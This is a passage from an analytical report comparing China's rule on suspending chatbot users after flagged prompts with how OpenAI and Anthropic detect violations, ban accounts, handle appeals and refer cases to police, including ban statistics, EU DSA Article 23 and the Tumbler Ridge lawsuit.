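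A more direct test would be to send prompts that are clearly illegal under Chinese law from ordinary accounts registered with mainland phone numbers, and note when the service stopped. This would be risky for the tester, because the accounts would be traceable to a real person and the provider may report illegal activity to the authorities.

### The CAC's 2026 campaign

Chinese regulators publish figures on action against accounts, but for a different kind of conduct. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that, by 2 September 2026, authorities in a national CAC campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against more than 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors.

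The published cases among the 49,000 accounts involve people showing AI-generated material to others, rather than chatbot users being suspended. The CAC's examples include social media accounts that used face-swapping and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, as well as websites and platforms whose AI characters had sexually explicit profiles or dialogue. *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (吴, 2026) adds AI-altered versions of classic works and accounts that used AI to post as paid commenters. Clause 7(g)(1), by contrast, applies even if only the chatbot receives the prompt.

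The CAC did not break down the 49,000 accounts by service or type of violation, so some could be chatbot accounts. Even if some are, the figure would be a poor measure of how often providers apply the rule. A provider that suspends a user after five flagged prompts is acting on its own filter, and the reports do not indicate that the CAC collects those decisions.

The numbers would probably be much larger if it did. At the illustrative false-flag rate of 1% used earlier, ten million users each sending 50 innocent prompts a day would produce about 1,500 wrongful suspensions daily. The total would pass 49,000 in about a month, before counting anyone who had broken the rules.

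According to the CAC, the companies behind Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and Tencent's Yuanbao tightened their review of training data and output under the campaign, and did more to comply with the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Xinhua does not mention checks on user input or sanctions against chatbot users. The CAC may have left these measures out of a short summary, but they do not appear to have been a priority.

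### Documented suspensions and penalties

The sources discussed here document no case in which a Chinese chatbot suspended a user over prompts, and no penalty on a provider for failing to check inputs or act against a user. The known penalties concern whether a service may operate at all. The 2025 cases mentioned earlier involved missing assessments or filings, and Ablove and colleagues cite a report that two AI sites had to close in July 2023 because they did not meet the legal requirements for offering such services.

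The lack of publicised suspensions is weak evidence that they are rare. Users suspended for a few days have little reason to publicise the prompts that led to the suspension, especially political ones. Providers have no duty to publish these cases, and any report required by Article 14 goes to the authorities.

The lack of reported penalties on providers is somewhat more informative, because Chinese regulators publicise cases to warn other companies. It suggests that they have not punished any provider publicly over this duty. They may still raise it privately during filing, when a reviewer can ask for changes before the service opens to the public.

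## How does the rule differ from the way Western AI companies enforce their usage policies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also scan prompts automatically and suspend or ban users, mainly under their own usage policies. They publish no number of violations that triggers a sanction, and they do not ban users merely for criticising a government. The Chinese and Western methods are closer than they were in early 2024. China's national standard now lets providers set their own limits, and in late 2026 OpenAI announced two measures that become harsher when a user repeats a violation.

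### Detection, review and sanctions

OpenAI checks content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal material. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

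Milder sanctions include warnings and limits on access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, severity and past violations as factors in choosing a sanction, but does not explain how OpenAI weighs them. According to an OpenAI help page, the company may first send a warning for some violations, then close the account permanently if the problem continues. Users can appeal. OpenAI "may" notify them of its reasons, but does not commit to doing so.

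Human review may also be less extensive than the policy suggests. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a developer in Kazakhstan complains that OpenAI closed an account in March 2026 without warning, named no violation and rejected the appeal within a day. The complaint is unconfirmed, but OpenAI's published policy would allow everything it describes.

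The two newer measures concern violence and child abuse. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions to interrupt harmful behaviour. Users who seek child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and repeated violations may lead to permanent removal, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*. Neither measure has a published numerical threshold, so both are about as vague as the "many times" in GB/T 45654-2025.

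Anthropic uses versions of its model, Claude, as classifiers. Each checks ongoing conversations for a particular kind of violation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The company warns users whose prompts seem to violate its policy and bans accounts for repeated violations, breaches of its terms of service or registration from an unsupported location. Banned users can log in to file an appeal.

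Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* links warnings for business customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the customer's entire API account. Anthropic therefore uses thresholds, at least for these warnings, but does not disclose the numbers. As under TC260-003, a few users could presumably put the whole company over the limit.

### What the contracts leave out

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms for six chatbots from the viewpoint of a consumer in the EU: Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat. Two annotators read each set of terms, using copies archived on 6 November 2025, and answered 59 standard questions about it. A colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle disagreements.

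All six sets of terms allow the company to suspend or terminate service for violations. None gives clear criteria for how serious a violation must be, or for whether it leads to suspension or termination. DeepSeek is one of the six, so this vagueness is not limited to Western companies.

Google's terms resemble the others in most respects. They restrict inputs and outputs, mention automated filtering and give users a way to get human intervention in a suspension or termination decision. Unlike the other five, they do not explicitly prohibit jailbreaking. A Google account also covers services other than Gemini, so a user who loses the whole account could lose much more than access to a chatbot.

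Pandit and colleagues left out policies and help pages that were not formally part of the contract. Their study might therefore exclude OpenAI's list of factors, but including it would not have changed the result much, because a list of factors is not a criterion.

They also object that all six companies hold users responsible for the model's output as well as their own input. Users cannot see the filter or the hidden instructions that the company adds to each prompt, so they cannot know what will count as a violation. Clause 7(g)(1) of TC260-003 is fairer in this respect, at least as written, because it counts only what a user enters or obviously tries to induce.

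### How many accounts the companies ban

Anthropic publishes a total every six months. The latest figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026), and the earlier ones come from the previous edition of that page.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
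| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold, but the company does not break them down by reason. The totals include people banned for being in unsupported regions or for other breaches of the terms, so the number banned for their prompts could be far smaller.

Appeals only roughly indicate how often Anthropic bans someone by mistake. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and there were no other mistakes, 0.37% of bans in the first half of 2026 were mistaken. If users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the figure was 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate is probably in between, because innocent users have more reason to appeal, though some will not bother. The success rate of appeals also tripled, which could be due to more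 mistakes, more generous reviewers or a different mix of bans.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports government data requests and child-safety reports for the same six months, but not the total number of banned accounts. OpenAI also publishes data on its moderation in the EU. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company includes warnings in its suspension category, so the category doesn't show how many users were suspended. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini.

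### A ban without a count

OpenAI's reports on misuse describe bans that would be hard to reproduce with a limit of three or five prohibited inputs. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banning users who appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One had asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a tool to scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to warn early of people's travel.

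Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance. A filter that judged each prompt separately might well have flagged nothing, because drafting a proposal or a brochure is ordinary office work. OpenAI instead considered the purpose of the work and who seemed to be behind it. OpenAI does not mention a number of violations.

The same report also shows how much this method depends on the company's judgement. One banned user it describes had asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. A journalist could legitimately send the same prompt. OpenAI apparently banned the user because it suspected a government link, but it does not publish the evidence for that link.

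### Comparing the two approaches

| | Chinese rules | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Regulation and standards, which providers address at filing | Mostly company policy and contract | Mostly company policy and contract |
| Trigger | Three in a row, five in a day or obvious inducement; provider-set limits in the newer standard | Severity, repetition and context | Repeated violations or other breaches; unpublished thresholds for API warnings |
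| Notice to the user | General rule announced under the newer standard; no individual notice required | Warning for some violations; reasons optional | Warning for prompts that seem to violate policy |
| Appeal | General complaints channel | Yes | Yes |
| Public total of bans | Not required | None on its transparency page | Every six months |
| Referral to authorities | Required for illegal activities | When there is an imminent and credible risk to others | Reports child abuse material |

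The two sides' lists of forbidden content overlap most on physical harm and crime. OpenAI's policies cover terrorism, violence, weapons development and the destruction of property or systems. TC260-003 names terrorism and violence, and its catch-all item for other content that Chinese law prohibits would cover help with building a bomb or writing malware. Both sides also act against child abuse material, fraud and harassment. A user who repeatedly asks for working malware risks losing their account in either system.

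TC260-003 and Western usage policies differ most clearly on political speech. A user who asks a Chinese chatbot for an essay in favour of Taiwanese independence may be entering separatist content, which counts toward a suspension. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies discussed here have no equivalent to this category or to the one for harming the image of the state. Western companies restrict some political activity, such as covert influence campaigns, but the offence is deception about who is speaking. The difference is less clear for false information, which TC260-003 also forbids and some Western terms mention, but the Chinese category is more dangerous to a dissident because the state controls what counts as false.

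### Is Western enforcement voluntary?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose most of their own rules, but some duties come from law. US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it, but does not require them to suspend the user. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 such reports and Anthropic filed 15,079.

The nearest Western counterpart to clause 7(g)(1) is Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online intermediaries. It requires online platforms to warn and then suspend, for a reasonable period, users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". Content is manifestly illegal if a layperson can tell it is illegal without any real analysis. Micro and small companies are generally exempt.

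Article 23 sets no fixed number, but it requires the platform to consider how many illegal items the user provided in a given period, what share they made up of everything the user provided, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. Five illegal posts among six are therefore assessed differently from five among 5,000, whereas TC260-003 does not take that proportion into account. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples of what it considers and how long a suspension lasts, which is more than either Chinese document requires.

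Article 23 of the DSA probably does not apply to an ordinary private chat. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and a prompt that only the chatbot receives does not fit that definition. Features for publishing chatbots, videos or forum posts fit it much better.

The companies' reports don't settle the matter. OpenAI includes ordinary ChatGPT in its DSA report and mentions suspensions under Article 23, but some DSA reporting duties also apply to services that are not platforms. Anthropic maintains that only some parts of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. In April 2026, a European Commission spokesman said that language models could fall under the law on a case-by-case basis (Williams and Meijer, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

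The Commission's stricter tier for very large services starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. But the DSA puts search engines in a separate category, and designating ChatGPT search as one would not bring private prompts under Article 23.

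Western enforcement is therefore partly required by law, although for most prompts the company still decides whether to suspend an account. OpenAI also says it must follow online safety laws in the UK and Australia and a Brazilian law on children, and litigation may add further duties.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence and banned her account, its strongest account sanction, but had not told the police.

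British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September 2026 for failing to warn the authorities, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The province wants damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

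Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. A few days later, OpenAI published a post setting out its criteria for police referrals. It notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the post for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. But as Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to publishing the number of bans.

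More referrals also mean more innocent people under investigation. In one case that OpenAI cites as a success, the authorities held a Brazilian farmer for 54 days, accusing him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo.

Suspending the user after three or five violations, as under TC260-003, would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI imposed a stronger sanction by banning the account. The relevant Chinese provision is Article 14 of the Interim Measures, which separately requires providers to report illegal activities. Even that duty might not have applied, because talking about gun violence is not necessarily illegal.

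### Fixed thresholds or discretion

With a published threshold, users know that they will not lose their account over one misjudged prompt. The threshold also slows down people who try one jailbreak after another, and no employee has to read the log first. A suspended user also has something specific to dispute, if the company reveals which prompts it counted.

This predictability depends as much on how clear the forbidden categories are as on the numerical limit. A student who knows that the limit is three still can't tell whether a question about 1989 counts toward it, so the safe choice is to avoid the subject, even if the question is lawful. This deterrent effect is plausible, but tests of blocked prompts can't measure how many questions people decide not to ask.

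Discretion allows a reviewer to distinguish a novelist from someone planning an attack, and to act on a single serious request or on a pattern spread over months. Stopping at four violations a day does not protect a user from sanctions. But as Pandit and colleagues found, users cannot tell from the contract exactly what is prohibited, and a ban without reasons is hard to appeal.

Which approach harms more innocent people depends largely on whether the filter's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose a student asks three lawful questions in a row about a separatist movement, and the filter has a 30% chance of wrongly flagging each. If three flags in a row trigger automatic suspension, the student's risk is 2.7% if the errors are independent and 30% if the filter treats all three questions alike. If a company instead has staff review each flag separately, and one review in ten wrongly bans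 the student, the risk is about 9% with independent errors and 8% if the filter treats the questions alike. Human review is therefore better for innocent users when the filter consistently misjudges a subject, which seems the more realistic case given how consistently the Chinese input filters blocked the same questions.

That advantage disappears if nobody reviews the flags. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and its staff can hardly have studied each one closely. At this scale, much of what companies call discretion is probably another automatic threshold that users cannot see.

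A provider could combine the two approaches by publishing a threshold that triggers a human review instead of a suspension, and by showing the user the flagged prompts. Attackers would learn how many attempts they could make before a review, but the reviewer could still consider earlier days and other accounts. The main obstacle is the cost of the reviews. In the earlier example of a service with ten million users, false flags would lead to about 1,500 reviews a day, or about 570,000 if they all fell on a tenth of the users.
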